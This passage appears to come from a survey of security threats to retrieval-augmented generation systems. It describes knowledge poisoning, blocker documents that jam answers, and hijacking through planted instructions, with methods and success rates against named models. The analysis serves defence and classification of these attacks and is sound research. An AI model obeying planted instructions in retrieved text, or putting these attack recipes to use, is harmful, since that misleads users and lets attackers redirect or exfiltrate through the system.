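An operator who checked the system with routine test questions would probably not notice this kind of poisoning. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

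### When has the attack succeeded?

Arzanipour and colleagues use a different test of success. Under their definition, the attack succeeds if the retriever returns at least one planted document for the target question q*:

$$r(q^{*},\, D \cup D_{\text{poi}}) \cap D_{\text{poi}} \neq \emptyset$$

Here D_poi is the set of planted documents. By this test, planting only the question succeeded every time in the experiment above, although the system gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. In the hospital example, a single planted passage would count as a success even if the assistant still answered "4 March".

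Knowledge poisoning harms users by giving them falsehoods, so its success rate should be based on answers. The number of retrieved documents is still a reasonable measure of exposure, as it was for unauthorised access.

Automatic counting can slightly overstate how often an attack succeeds. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. In one case, GPT-4 said the false composer of a musical was correct "in an alternate universe" and then named the real one, but the automatic test still counted this as a success. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%.

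A success rate also leaves out wrong answers that the attacker did not choose. In RAG Security Bench's 62% result, 27% of the answers were correct and the other 11% were neither correct nor the attacker's. Some of that 11% might have been wrong without an attack, but an operator would still want to know about them.

### Poisoning with a single passage

Planting five passages for every question takes effort and may attract attention. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) limit the attacker to one passage per question. Their attack, CorruptRAG, also begins the passage with the target question. The passage then describes the correct answer as outdated and claims that recent data confirm the false one.

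This exploits language models' tendency to favour recent information. It also gives the model a reason to discount the genuine passages. If the planted hospital note claims that some records still show an old date of 4 March, d1 looks like one of the outdated ones. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system.

On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG succeeded 85% to 97% of the time across four OpenAI models, while PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 69% of the time. Both attacks were limited to one passage. A second version of CorruptRAG uses a language model to rewrite the claims as connected prose, which is meant to affect related questions as well.

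*ToxicRAG* (2026) also allows one document per question, but its attacker writes the document without using any of the target system's outputs. Such an attacker would leave no suspicious queries in the logs before planting it.

### When the context already contains the truth

RAG Security Bench covers 13 attacks. Seven are meant to make the system give an answer the attacker chose, and the other six to make it refuse to answer. On the original Natural Questions collection, the first seven succeeded 51% to 97% of the time. Their success rates fell sharply on a medium and a large expansion of the collection, which added more passages containing the correct answers.

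| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

The added passages compete with the planted ones for places in the retriever's results. In the original collection, the retriever found only one passage with the correct answer for most questions, so planted passages had little competition. A retrieval score of 1 means that the retriever returned only planted passages. PoisonedRAG's score fell from 0.96 to 0.19 with the large expansion.

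Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested a defence that gives the model more correct information. The defence cut the success rate of single-passage PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but it cut the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. This may be because the planted passage stayed in the context in their test, whereas in RAG Security Bench the correct passages often kept it out.

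Redundancy therefore protects facts that many documents repeat, such as the name of a capital city. The scanner's repair date appears only in d1, so it lacks this protection. Much of the information in an organisation's private knowledge base is probably like the repair date, so success rates on the original collections may be the better guide to the organisation's risk.

### Competing attackers

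Several parties may want different false answers to the same question, for example in an election or a comparison of rival products. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks alone and against one another. In each round of competition, two or more attackers targeted the same question, each with a different wrong answer. The researchers rotated the answers among attackers so that none benefited from having an easier one.

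| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, without access | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable. If four equally strong attackers want different answers, each can expect to win at most a quarter of the time. The ranking of the attacks is more informative. AdvDecoding looks much weaker than PoisonedRAG when each acts alone, but it consistently beat the version of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever when the two competed directly.

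To compare the attacks, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave each a strength θ, using a model originally designed for ranking from paired comparisons:

$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE should win about 87% of its contests against the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever, based on their strengths of 1.69 and −0.23. GASLITE moves its passages up the ranking by using the embedding model's gradients, which show how changing a passage's text would change its score. This gives it a large advantage when many planted passages compete for a few places.

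Rivalry makes each attacker less likely to win, but it doesn't necessarily help the user, who may simply receive a different falsehood.

### Questions the attacker cannot predict

PoisonedRAG requires the attacker to know the target question in advance, though not its exact wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions before retrieval, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%. Other attacks work on a wider range of questions.

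A trigger attack affects every question that contains a chosen word or phrase, such as a company's name. Arzanipour and colleagues define it formally, but in their definition the attacker writes the planted document after the user's question arrives. A real attacker has to plant the document beforehand. A better definition would have the attacker choose the passage P with the highest average similarity to all questions containing the trigger, written Q_T:

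$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q_T}\left[\text{sim}(E(P), E(q))\right]$$

Here E converts text into an embedding.

The evidence that trigger attacks work is mixed. RAG Security Bench tested three of them as ways to make a system refuse questions. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded 99% of the time, BadRAG 35% and Phantom never. BadRAG and Phantom had performed much better in their original studies. The attacker needs access to the retriever for all three attacks, and for AgentPoison must also know what is in the knowledge base. AgentPoison's trigger is optimised, so it may be a phrase that users would rarely type, in which case the attacker would also need a way to get it into users' questions.

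Other attacks try to shift a system's position on a whole topic. Xu and colleagues describe Topic-FlipRAG, which does this without knowing the exact questions users will ask. On a collection of controversial issues, it had an "attack success value" of 0.49 with one model and 0.48 with another. This value measures the effect across a range of questions, so it can't be compared with PoisonedRAG's 97%. Such a shift would be hard to spot in a single answer, because an answer that favours one side of a debate may contain no false statement.

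Little research covers defences against these broader attacks. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 31 describe attacks on future questions or documents that the attacker cannot specify in advance, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

Attackers can also poison an agent's memory. Some agents store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve similar ones when a new task arrives. A planted record can cause a harmful action, such as calling a particular tool, instead of a false answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the AgentPoison attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. RAG Security Bench found that ordinary poisoning attacks needed only minimal changes to work on agents, because agents also search their memory by similarity.

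Memory poisoning only partly fits the class definition. A planted record could make a hospital agent order the wrong scanner part without the agent ever telling a user anything false, so an operator who counted only false answers would miss the attack.

### Documents that stop the system from answering

A planted document can also suppress an answer. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), and they call the planted text a blocker document. A business could use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. Jamming is harder to notice than a false answer because language models often decline to answer and a user cannot fact-check a refusal.

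A blocker begins with the target question, like a PoisonedRAG passage. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of producing the rest. One was a planted instruction to refuse, and another was a text written by GPT-4. Their own method searches for a string of 50 tokens that causes a refusal:

1. Choose one position in the string at random and try 32 replacement tokens there.
2. Put each version into the knowledge base and ask the system the target question.
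3. Keep the version whose answer is closest in meaning to a refusal, then repeat.

The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever or generator the system uses. Across six open models and two collections, a single optimised blocker stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had previously answered. Planted instructions blocked more in some tests, up to 90%, but they depend on the model following instructions in retrieved text. The texts written by GPT-4 blocked 1% to 53% of the questions.

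The search would be slow against many real systems. It took an average of 160 rounds, or about 5,100 trial versions, and the system has to index each version before the attacker can test it. At one version per day, the search would take about 14 years. An attacker could run the search on a private copy with a different model, but blockers built for one of the six models worked on another at most 19% of the time.

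Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable to jamming. A model scores higher partly by being reluctant to give unsafe answers, and blocker documents exploit that reluctance.

Like other attacks on availability, jamming fits none of Yao and colleagues' five classes. It doesn't fit knowledge poisoning, because a refusal to discuss the scanner contains no claim about when it was repaired. Under PoisonedRAG's measure, a refusal would count as a failed attack.

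Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by separately recording where an attack enters and what it damages. They place blocker documents under knowledge poisoning, because the attacker plants a document, and list availability as the objective. The five-class scheme could do the same, or add a sixth class. Either way, the operator would need a separate measure, such as the share of previously answered questions that the system now refuses.

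### Does poisoned text look abnormal?

Yao and colleagues state that poisoned text deviates from the natural distribution of text. If so, an operator could find it by looking for unusual writing. The standard measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

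A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Random strings have much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

Some planted documents have unusually high perplexity, such as Shafran and colleagues' optimised blockers, which contain strings of unrelated tokens. But the false text in PoisonedRAG is ordinary prose written by GPT-4, and Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of it would also flag a large share of genuine documents.

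In RAG Security Bench, a perplexity filter did not lower any of the 13 attack success rates on Natural Questions by more than two percentage points. It even failed to stop the optimised blockers, which are strings of unrelated tokens. The filter's threshold may have been too lenient, so this result does not show that such strings are hard to detect.

A language model used as a detector did no better against CorruptRAG. In Zhang and colleagues' test, it flagged 10% of the poisoned texts and 20% of the harmless ones.

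Xu and colleagues conclude that newer poisoned documents are "fluent, retrievable, corpus-fitting", while many defences still assume that they stand out. This is a judgement from reading the studies rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the experiments. Yao and colleagues' statement therefore describes one way of writing poisoned documents and should not be part of the definition of this class of attack.

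Planted documents can still be unusual in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. For example, few repair logs begin with a user's question, so an operator could look for passages that match a query almost word for word. But this would also flag genuine lists of frequently asked questions, and the HotpotQA result shows that the attack can sometimes work without including the question.

In the hardest case, the supplier submits an ordinary repair report with the wrong date. Apart from the date, it could match a genuine report, so no test of the writing would identify it as false. The hospital would have to check who submitted the report and whether the service records support it.

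## What separates hijacking from poisoning?

Poisoning supplies false evidence for the user's task, while hijacking replaces the task. A supplier could poison the hospital assistant by planting a report with a false repair date, or hijack it by planting one with instructions to ignore the question and advertise a service contract.

### What does the attacker change?

Yao and colleagues define hijacking differently in their formal definition. There, the adversarial collector alters the client's query q to a manipulated query q′, and the generator f returns a different answer w′:

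$$g_{hi}(f, q, q') = w'$$

The paper also calls hijacking a variant of the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts a message and changes it in transit. The collector it describes cannot do this, because the collector can change stored documents but has no access to queries. The paper's experiment doesn't do it either, since it plants documents and doesn't change the queries.

Arzanipour and colleagues also use the symbol q′, but for the query combined with the retrieved documents. With that meaning, a planted document would change q′, but so would every other retrieved document, including the genuine repair log d1 and a report with a false date. The definition would therefore no longer separate hijacking from poisoning.

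The attacker's aim doesn't separate hijacking from poisoning either. Yao and colleagues describe the aim of hijacking as making the response deviate from the client's original intent. But someone who asks for a repair date wants the true one, so a poisoned response that gives a false date also deviates from that intent. Their examples overlap too, with political misinformation listed under hijacking and fake news under poisoning.

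A better definition would refer to the task that the answer carries out. Let t₀ be the task set by the query and the system prompt, and let t(y) be the task that an answer y performs. A set of planted documents Γ hijacks the conversation if:

$$t\big(f(q, p, r(q, D))\big) = t_0 \quad \text{but} \quad t\big(f(q, p, r(q, D \cup \Gamma))\big) \neq t_0$$

In poisoning, the second answer still performs t₀ but gets the facts wrong. An answer that gives the repair date and then adds an advertisement counts as hijacking, because it also performs a task that nobody with authority assigned.

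The first condition excludes cases where the model would have gone off task anyway. Tests of attacks need the same check. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) found faults in existing injection benchmarks by running each item without an injection and checking whether it was still scored as a successful attack.

This definition has a weakness, because an attacker can also use an instruction to produce a false answer. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) separates the instruction an attacker plants from the outcome the attacker wants. Suppose one planted report gives a false repair date of 9 January, and another orders the assistant to answer "9 January" whatever the records show. Both could produce the same answer, so an analyst would have to look at how the planted text worked.

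### The three parts of HijackRAG

Yao and colleagues took their hijacking passages from an attack that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HijackRAG*. Each planted text has three parts:

- **The retrieval text** gets the document into the context. In the simplest version it is a copy of the target question, as in PoisonedRAG. An attacker with access to the retriever can optimise the wording instead.
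- **The hijack text** draws the model's attention away from the question. The researchers adapted it from prompts in HackAPrompt, a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 attacks on language models. They removed long, irrelevant and repetitive prompts and turned the rest into templates.
- **The instruction text** tells the model what to do instead. It could ask for spam, personal details from users or the system prompt. In the experiments, it told the model to print a fixed phrase announcing that someone had hacked it, because a program can easily check for that.

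Zhang, Li and colleagues chose 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They planted five texts per question, and the system retrieved five passages. With three small open models (Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and ChatGLM3 6B), the simple version of the attack succeeded 90% to 97% of the time. Success also depended on the retriever, and ranged from 73% to 85% with the original version of one called Contriever.

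The table shows what happened on Natural Questions with Llama 3 when the researchers left out a part.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 99% | 91% |
| No hijack text | 99% | 23% |
| No retrieval text | 0% | 0% |

Without the hijack text, the model obeyed the planted commands less than a quarter of the time, even though they filled almost the whole context. Getting an instruction into the context was not enough to make even a small model from 2024 follow it reliably. Optimising the retrieval text made the attack slightly less successful overall, perhaps because the optimised text read less naturally.

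Zhang, Li and colleagues state the attacker's goal with essentially the same formula as PoisonedRAG. The formula fits both hijacking and poisoning because the attacker's chosen answer can be a false date or a phrase unrelated to the question.

Genuine passages may weaken poisoning more than hijacking. PoisonedRAG succeeded less than half the time on HotpotQA when genuine passages made up most of a much larger context. HijackRAG's success rate fell to between 69% and 88% when the system retrieved ten passages instead of five, then stayed fairly stable as the number rose to 50. One possible reason is that genuine passages can contradict a false claim but not an instruction. The two experiments used different models, however, so this comparison is only suggestive.

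### From typed commands to planted ones

HijackRAG belongs to a longer line of work on prompt injection. In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro divided prompt injection attacks into goal hijacking and prompt leaking. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes this division as one of the field's early taxonomies. Prompt leaking corresponds to reconnaissance in the five-class scheme.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) summarise that paper's four delivery methods. An attacker can leave an instruction on a web page, send it (for example, by email), trick a user into pasting it, or use a small instruction to make the model fetch a larger one. Leaving it on a page that the system later collects is the most similar to planting a document in a knowledge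 base.

BIPIA, a benchmark by Yi, Xie and colleagues, made these attacks easier to compare. It covers tasks such as reading email, using web pages and answering questions, and places the injected task anywhere in the supplied text. Results still depend on how attacks are scored. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and counts an attack as successful if the answer shows any influence from the injected task, even if it also does what the user asked. A stricter rule that counted only answers that abandon the user's task would give lower success rates.

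Many early experiments skipped retrieval. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that researchers often put the malicious text in an email the user then asked about, or in a collection with no other malicious or competing text. When Chang, Bao and colleagues planted ordinary instructions in 11 standard collections, natural queries never retrieved them.

An attacker can get an instruction retrieved by putting a short string, sometimes only ten tokens long, in front of it. A program samples many candidate strings, uses the embedding model to measure how close each one brings the document to the target query, and then samples more strings like the best ones. This method achieved nearly 100% retrieval and cost as little as $0.21 per query. In one test with several cooperating agents, a single planted email made GPT-4o send out secret login keys about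 80% of the time.

Chang, Bao and colleagues found that the simpler method of copying the question brought only modest gains, whereas in HijackRAG it worked almost every time. Different collections, embedding models or planted instructions might explain the difference. In both studies, the part that gets the document retrieved can be separated from the part that does the harm. Chang, Bao and colleagues list misinformation among the possible contents, so the same retrieval text could accompany a false fact as easily as a command.

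### Do planted instructions work on newer models?

Developers have trained later models to resist injected instructions, with uneven results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants planted instructions meant to make an agent take a harmful action and, usually, hide it from the user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

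The researchers call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But the rates are for single attempts, and a real attacker may try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.5% chance of success on each would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

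Other tests from 2026 found higher rates:

- *LivePI* (2026) reports 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.8% for GLM-5 and 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex.
- *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports 58.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its developer's own agent software.
- *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% when a language model judged success and 15.4% when a simpler automatic check did.

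Results from different tests can't be used to rank models, because they also depend on where the text is planted and how skilled the attacker is. In *LivePI*, instructions planted in group chats succeeded against every model, while those in emails succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. A model's limitations can also lower the attack success rate. In the *DTap* test, one open model did better than the GPT models partly because its limited context made it miss the planted text.

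A stronger attacker can succeed more often against the same model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios with Gemini Flash 3.6 as the target, while an attack that adapted to the model's responses broke 6, using at most 25 queries on each. The paper concludes that prompt injection remains unsolved.

All these tests use agents that can take actions. The rates may not apply to an assistant that only answers questions, since an attacker has less to gain from hijacking it. The tests do show that hijacking still works on models much more capable than those in the HijackRAG experiments.

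### Evidence or instruction?

The standard account of prompt injection suggests a test for separating hijacking from poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis describe a properly behaved model as one that follows the system prompt and the user, and treats retrieved text strictly as data. The test is whether a planted passage would still achieve the attacker's aim against a model that does this perfectly but believes whatever its documents state. If it would, the passage works as evidence and belongs to poisoning. Otherwise, it works as an instruction and belongs to hijacking.

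| Planted passage | User's question | Answer from an evidence-only model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug leaflet giving ten times the correct dose | What is the usual dose? | The false dose | Poisoning |
| A hidden command to send every user to an outside website | When was the scanner last repaired? | 4 March | Hijacking |
| A repair report ordering the assistant to advertise a service contract | When was the scanner last repaired? | 4 March, without the advertisement | Hijacking |
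| A repair report that praises the service contract but gives no order | When was the scanner last repaired? | 4 March, perhaps with a mention of the contract | Unclear |
| A rival manufacturer's review calling the scanner unreliable | Which scanner should we buy? | A recommendation against the scanner | Poisoning, with doubts |

The false dose and the hidden command are easy to classify, but the advertisement's category depends on how the attacker writes it. Yao and colleagues count adverts as hijacking, which is right when the advert gives the model a direct order. If a model mentions the contract only because it misjudges what is relevant, it has followed no instruction, although the answer still serves the attacker.

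The review acts as evidence, but it may contain only opinions, so it fits poorly in a class defined by false or harmful content presented as fact. It may also end by telling readers to buy another brand. An evidence-only model could weigh that sentence as the reviewer's advice, so an imperative sentence is not always an injected instruction.

The test is hardest to apply when the user wants the model to follow a document. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe. The baking temperature is an instruction from an outside source, but obeying it serves the user's goal. If a hospital technician asks an agent to carry out the steps in a maintenance manual, and an attacker has added a harmful step, that step is both false evidence about the correct procedure and an instruction the agent executes. *Semantic Overlays* marks untrusted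 text as data inside the model. The attacks that still succeeded all involved someone explicitly asking the model to use the data as instructions.

Optimised blocker documents are also hard to classify. Their strings of unrelated tokens provide no evidence for refusing to answer a question, so they would count as hijacking under the test, yet they contain no readable instruction.

No existing model always treats retrieved text only as evidence, so the test is a thought experiment. An analyst could approximate it by rewriting the planted command as a plain statement and checking whether the attack still works.

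### Drawing the line by authority

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, classify planted content by its source's authority rather than by its wording. They call it indirect prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, and misinformation if it makes a false claim about something the source does have authority over.

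In their main example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The authorised refund in the record is $899.99, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the buyer's figure is an injection even if the evidence contains no command. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation.

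The researchers built 90 such cases and wrote up to six kinds of attack for each, all meant to produce the same harmful result. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, with and without a defence that detects and removes injected text.

| What the planted text targets | Example from the refund case | Success with no defence | Success with detection and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
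| The goal | An order to refund the larger sum | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The decision rule | A claim that policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A warning that a smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | A claim that the system cannot process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | A claim that the recorded sum leaves out an allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
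| The current facts | A false statement of the authorised total | 18.6% | 12.1% |

All six examples are injections under the authority rule. Under the evidence-only test, the instruction in the first row is hijacking. The other five would be poisoning, because they are claims that a credulous model might believe. The poisoning label is uncertain, though, because a model that strictly followed the user would rely on the order record and disregard the buyer.

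The results support both ways of dividing the attacks. False claims can redirect a decision as effectively as commands, so a definition of injection limited to commands would miss much of the danger. But the defence removed commands far more reliably than false claims. In a closer analysis of two models, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal, compared with 26% to 34% of those on the current facts or the meaning of a record. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of text a defence was tested on.

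Authority is also difficult to apply to an ordinary knowledge base. The technician who repaired the scanner has authority over the repair date, so a false date in the technician's report would be misinformation. If the same report misstated the hospital's purchasing policy, that would be an injection. To tell the two apart, the hospital would need a record of who has authority over what, and few documents come with one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues avoided this problem by having the user's request settle who had authority in every case. Even so, their two annotators agreed on that condition in only 84.7% of the designed cases, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions.

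### Should the two classes be one?

Some researchers do not separate the classes. Arzanipour and colleagues give poisoning two aims: to produce harmful, misleading or incorrect output, and to force particular content, such as a brand name, into the answer even if that content is unrelated to the question. The second aim covers the advertisements that Yao and colleagues call hijacking.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, takes a similar approach. In MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* entry, the planted content may include false information, injected instructions or false entries. In its *Retrieval Content Crafting* entry, the crafted content may stand alone or accompany a prompt injection. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) goes further and uses "knowledge base poisoning" for a way of delivering injected instructions,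 such as by hiding commands in a product review. *ToxicRAG*, by contrast, describes planting false statements as related to prompt injection but distinct from it.

A single class for both attacks has advantages. Analysts would not have to argue over how to classify the advertisement or the maintenance manual. Operators also start defending against both attacks in the same way, by restricting who can add documents, recording where each one came from and checking new ones before indexing them.

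Yao and colleagues' firewall also seems to work without distinguishing hijacking from poisoning. It detected hijacking with an AUROC of 0.967 to 0.999 and poisoning with an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.997. However, much of the fake news they planted probably had little to do with the user's question, so the firewall may have detected a change of subject in both cases. A false repair date in an otherwise normal report would be a harder test.

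Merging the classes would also hide large differences between attacks. Watson and colleagues planted several kinds of text in industrial documents and prompts, then had models generate reports from them. Orders to override its instructions never worked on a version of Claude Sonnet, but attempts to falsify information succeeded 45% of the time. For GPT-4o, the success rates were 30% and 100%. The average success rate against Claude across all five kinds of attack was 10.7%, which would badly understate the risk of a false entry in a safety report.

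These figures don't cleanly compare evidence with instructions. Some of the falsification attempts told the model that a value was wrong and needed changing, which is partly a command, and half of the trials placed the attack in the prompt instead of the document. Watson and colleagues suggest that such requests succeed because they resemble ordinary corrections. They propose comparing several sources of truth, which would do little against a command to display an advertisement.

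Labelling the route and the effect separately therefore seems better, as it does with blocker documents. One document can also have both effects. A forged service report might give a false repair date of 9 January and order the assistant to ignore every other record. If the hospital's filter removed only the order, the false date would still reach the model.

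## At which stage does each attack act, and where can it be stopped?

The forged service report must pass through every stage of the hospital's system before its false date reaches a user, so the hospital has several chances to stop it. At ingestion, when the system chunks and indexes new documents, staff could notice that the report did not come from the technician's account. At retrieval, a filter could discard any passage that copies the user's question almost word for word. While assembling the context, the system could strip out the report's instruction to ignore other records. At generation, the system could answer from each chunk separately and find that the dates disagree.

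Each check needs different information. For example, only the check at ingestion can use the supplier's identity, unless the index records who supplied each chunk.

### Where the attacker acts, what fails and where the harm shows

Researchers who assign an attack to a stage may mean the stage where the attacker acts, the stage whose failure lets the attack succeed, or the stage where the harm becomes visible. In the matrix below, "fails" marks the stage that was supposed to prevent the harm and had enough information to do so. Identifying that stage is partly a matter of judgement.

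| Class | Ingestion | Retrieval | Context | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Not involved | Not involved | Attacker acts: the query joins the system prompt | Fails: the model reveals the prompt. Harm shows |
| Data exfiltration | May index private details that no task needs | Attacker acts: the query selects private chunks | Attacker acts: the query asks for their contents | Fails: the answer reveals too much. Harm shows |
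| Unauthorised access | May lose the access labels | Attacker acts. Fails: the search returns a forbidden chunk | Harm begins: forbidden text is present | Harm reaches the user if the answer uses that text |
| Knowledge poisoning | Attacker acts. Fails: the index accepts a false document | Passes it on | False text competes with genuine text | Harm shows: the answer is false |
| Conversation hijacking | Attacker acts: the index accepts a document containing an order | Passes it on | The order sits among the evidence | Fails: the model obeys. Harm shows |

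Identifying the stage that fails helps distinguish the classes in two pairs that are easy to confuse. Poisoning and hijacking both enter at ingestion. Hijacking is a failure at generation, because the model could have treated an order in a repair report as text. Poisoning is a failure at an earlier stage, because the model has no way to detect that a repair date is false. Exfiltration and unauthorised access both use queries, but the system fails at generation in exfiltration and at retrieval in unauthorised access.

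In all five classes, the harm can appear in the answer, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If the assistant gives the wrong repair date, the cause could be a planted report, an honest typing error or a mistake by the model. An operator who monitors only the answers would see the problem but wouldn't know which stage to fix.

Reconnaissance is unusual because it doesn't need retrieval. An attacker could extract the system prompt from an assistant with an empty knowledge base, so controls on documents would not prevent this.

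### How surveys divide the pipeline

Recent surveys define the stages differently. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses three modules, while Xu and colleagues use six stages that run from the original sources to the delivered answer. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) combines indexing with retrieval but treats context construction as a separate stage. Bodea and colleagues list five points where private information can leak. The table shows where each survey puts two familiar attacks.

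| Survey | Division | Poisoned documents | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Database construction, retriever, generator | Database construction | Generator |
| Palanisamy and colleagues | Query, retrieval and index, context construction, generation | Retrieval and index | Retrieval output |
| Xu and colleagues | Sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, response | Before retrieval | A separate category for extraction |
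| Bodea and colleagues | Dataset, vector database, retrieved chunks, answer, user's prompt | Separate list of attacks | Separate list of attacks |

The surveys place membership inference at different stages because the attacker uses the generator's answer to learn whether the retriever found a particular document. Both placements are reasonable, but an operator who treats it as a generation problem might filter answers, while one who treats it as a retrieval problem might block queries that match a stored document too closely.

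*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also uses "stage" in more than one sense. It first places poisoning at database construction, where the attacker acts, and later describes it as an attack on the retriever and the generator, the two components the planted text has to mislead.

Bodea and colleagues divide the system by where the information is, not by what the attacker does. A dataset can leak from an unprotected shared drive, and a vector database can leak through weak login settings. Someone with access to the retrieval software could make it favour confidential chunks. Answers can leak a second time from saved conversations.

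Their fifth leakage point, the prompt, is the user's question, not the system prompt that reconnaissance targets. For example, a clinician might type a patient's name and symptoms into the assistant, which stores the question and later reveals it to someone else. The private information comes from the user and may never have been in the knowledge base, so the five-class scheme has no obvious place for this leak.

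Preventing leakage at an early stage can also make the system less useful. If the hospital removes patients' names before indexing d4, the names cannot leak from d4 at any later stage, but a clinician who searches for the patient by name may no longer find the note. Removing names only from the answers would keep the search working but leave the names in the index and the context.

### Attacks on the space in the context

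Palanisamy and colleagues describe an attack on how the system fills the model's context, a step that a simpler division into stages could easily leave out. The context has limited room, so the system needs rules for which retrieved text to include, in what order, and where to cut it. An attacker can exploit those rules to push out genuine evidence.

Suppose the hospital's context has room for 600 words of retrieved text and the system fills it in order of score. A supplier plants a 590-word guide to ultrasound scanners that scores 0.95, ahead of the repair log d1 at 0.91. The guide leaves room for only 10 words of d1, so the system cuts off the log before the repair date. The assistant then replies that it cannot find the date.

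Every sentence in the guide may be true and relevant, and the guide need not contain any instructions. A filter that checked the guide by itself would not flag it, because the harm comes from its length and the way the system fills the context. The attack is therefore neither poisoning nor hijacking as Yao and colleagues define them. Suggested defences include cutting text only at natural breaks and limiting how much space one source can take. A limit of 200 words per document would have left room for d1.

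### SLOT

Xu and colleagues use several labels for each paper instead of a single stage. Their scheme, SLOT, takes its name from the four labels:

- **Surface** is the point where an attacker acts.
- **Layer** is the matching point where a defence intervenes.
- **Objective** is the property at risk: integrity, availability or confidentiality.
- **Target** is either a question or record that the attacker has chosen in advance, or a broad effect on questions or records that the attacker cannot specify.

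Attacks are classified by surface, objective and target, and defences by layer, objective and target. PoisonedRAG, for example, acts before retrieval, damages integrity and has a known target. The interrogation attack and RAGCrawler both extract information and damage confidentiality, but the interrogation attack tests for a chosen document, while RAGCrawler collects whatever it can find.

The table shows how Xu and colleagues classified 64 attack papers and 56 defence papers. The last column adds the closest of the five classes.

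| Surface | Matching layer | Attack papers | Defence papers | Closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Integrity and origin of the knowledge base | 42 | 4 | Knowledge poisoning, most hijacking |
| At retrieval | Protection of the search | 5 | 12 | None |
| In the context | Isolation of retrieved text and robust generation | 1 | 21 | Conversation hijacking |
| Extraction | Access control and confidentiality | 16 | 19 | Data exfiltration, unauthorised access |

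Unlike the other categories, extraction describes what the attacker takes rather than when the attacker acts. The objective label adds little in that row because every extraction attack targets confidentiality.

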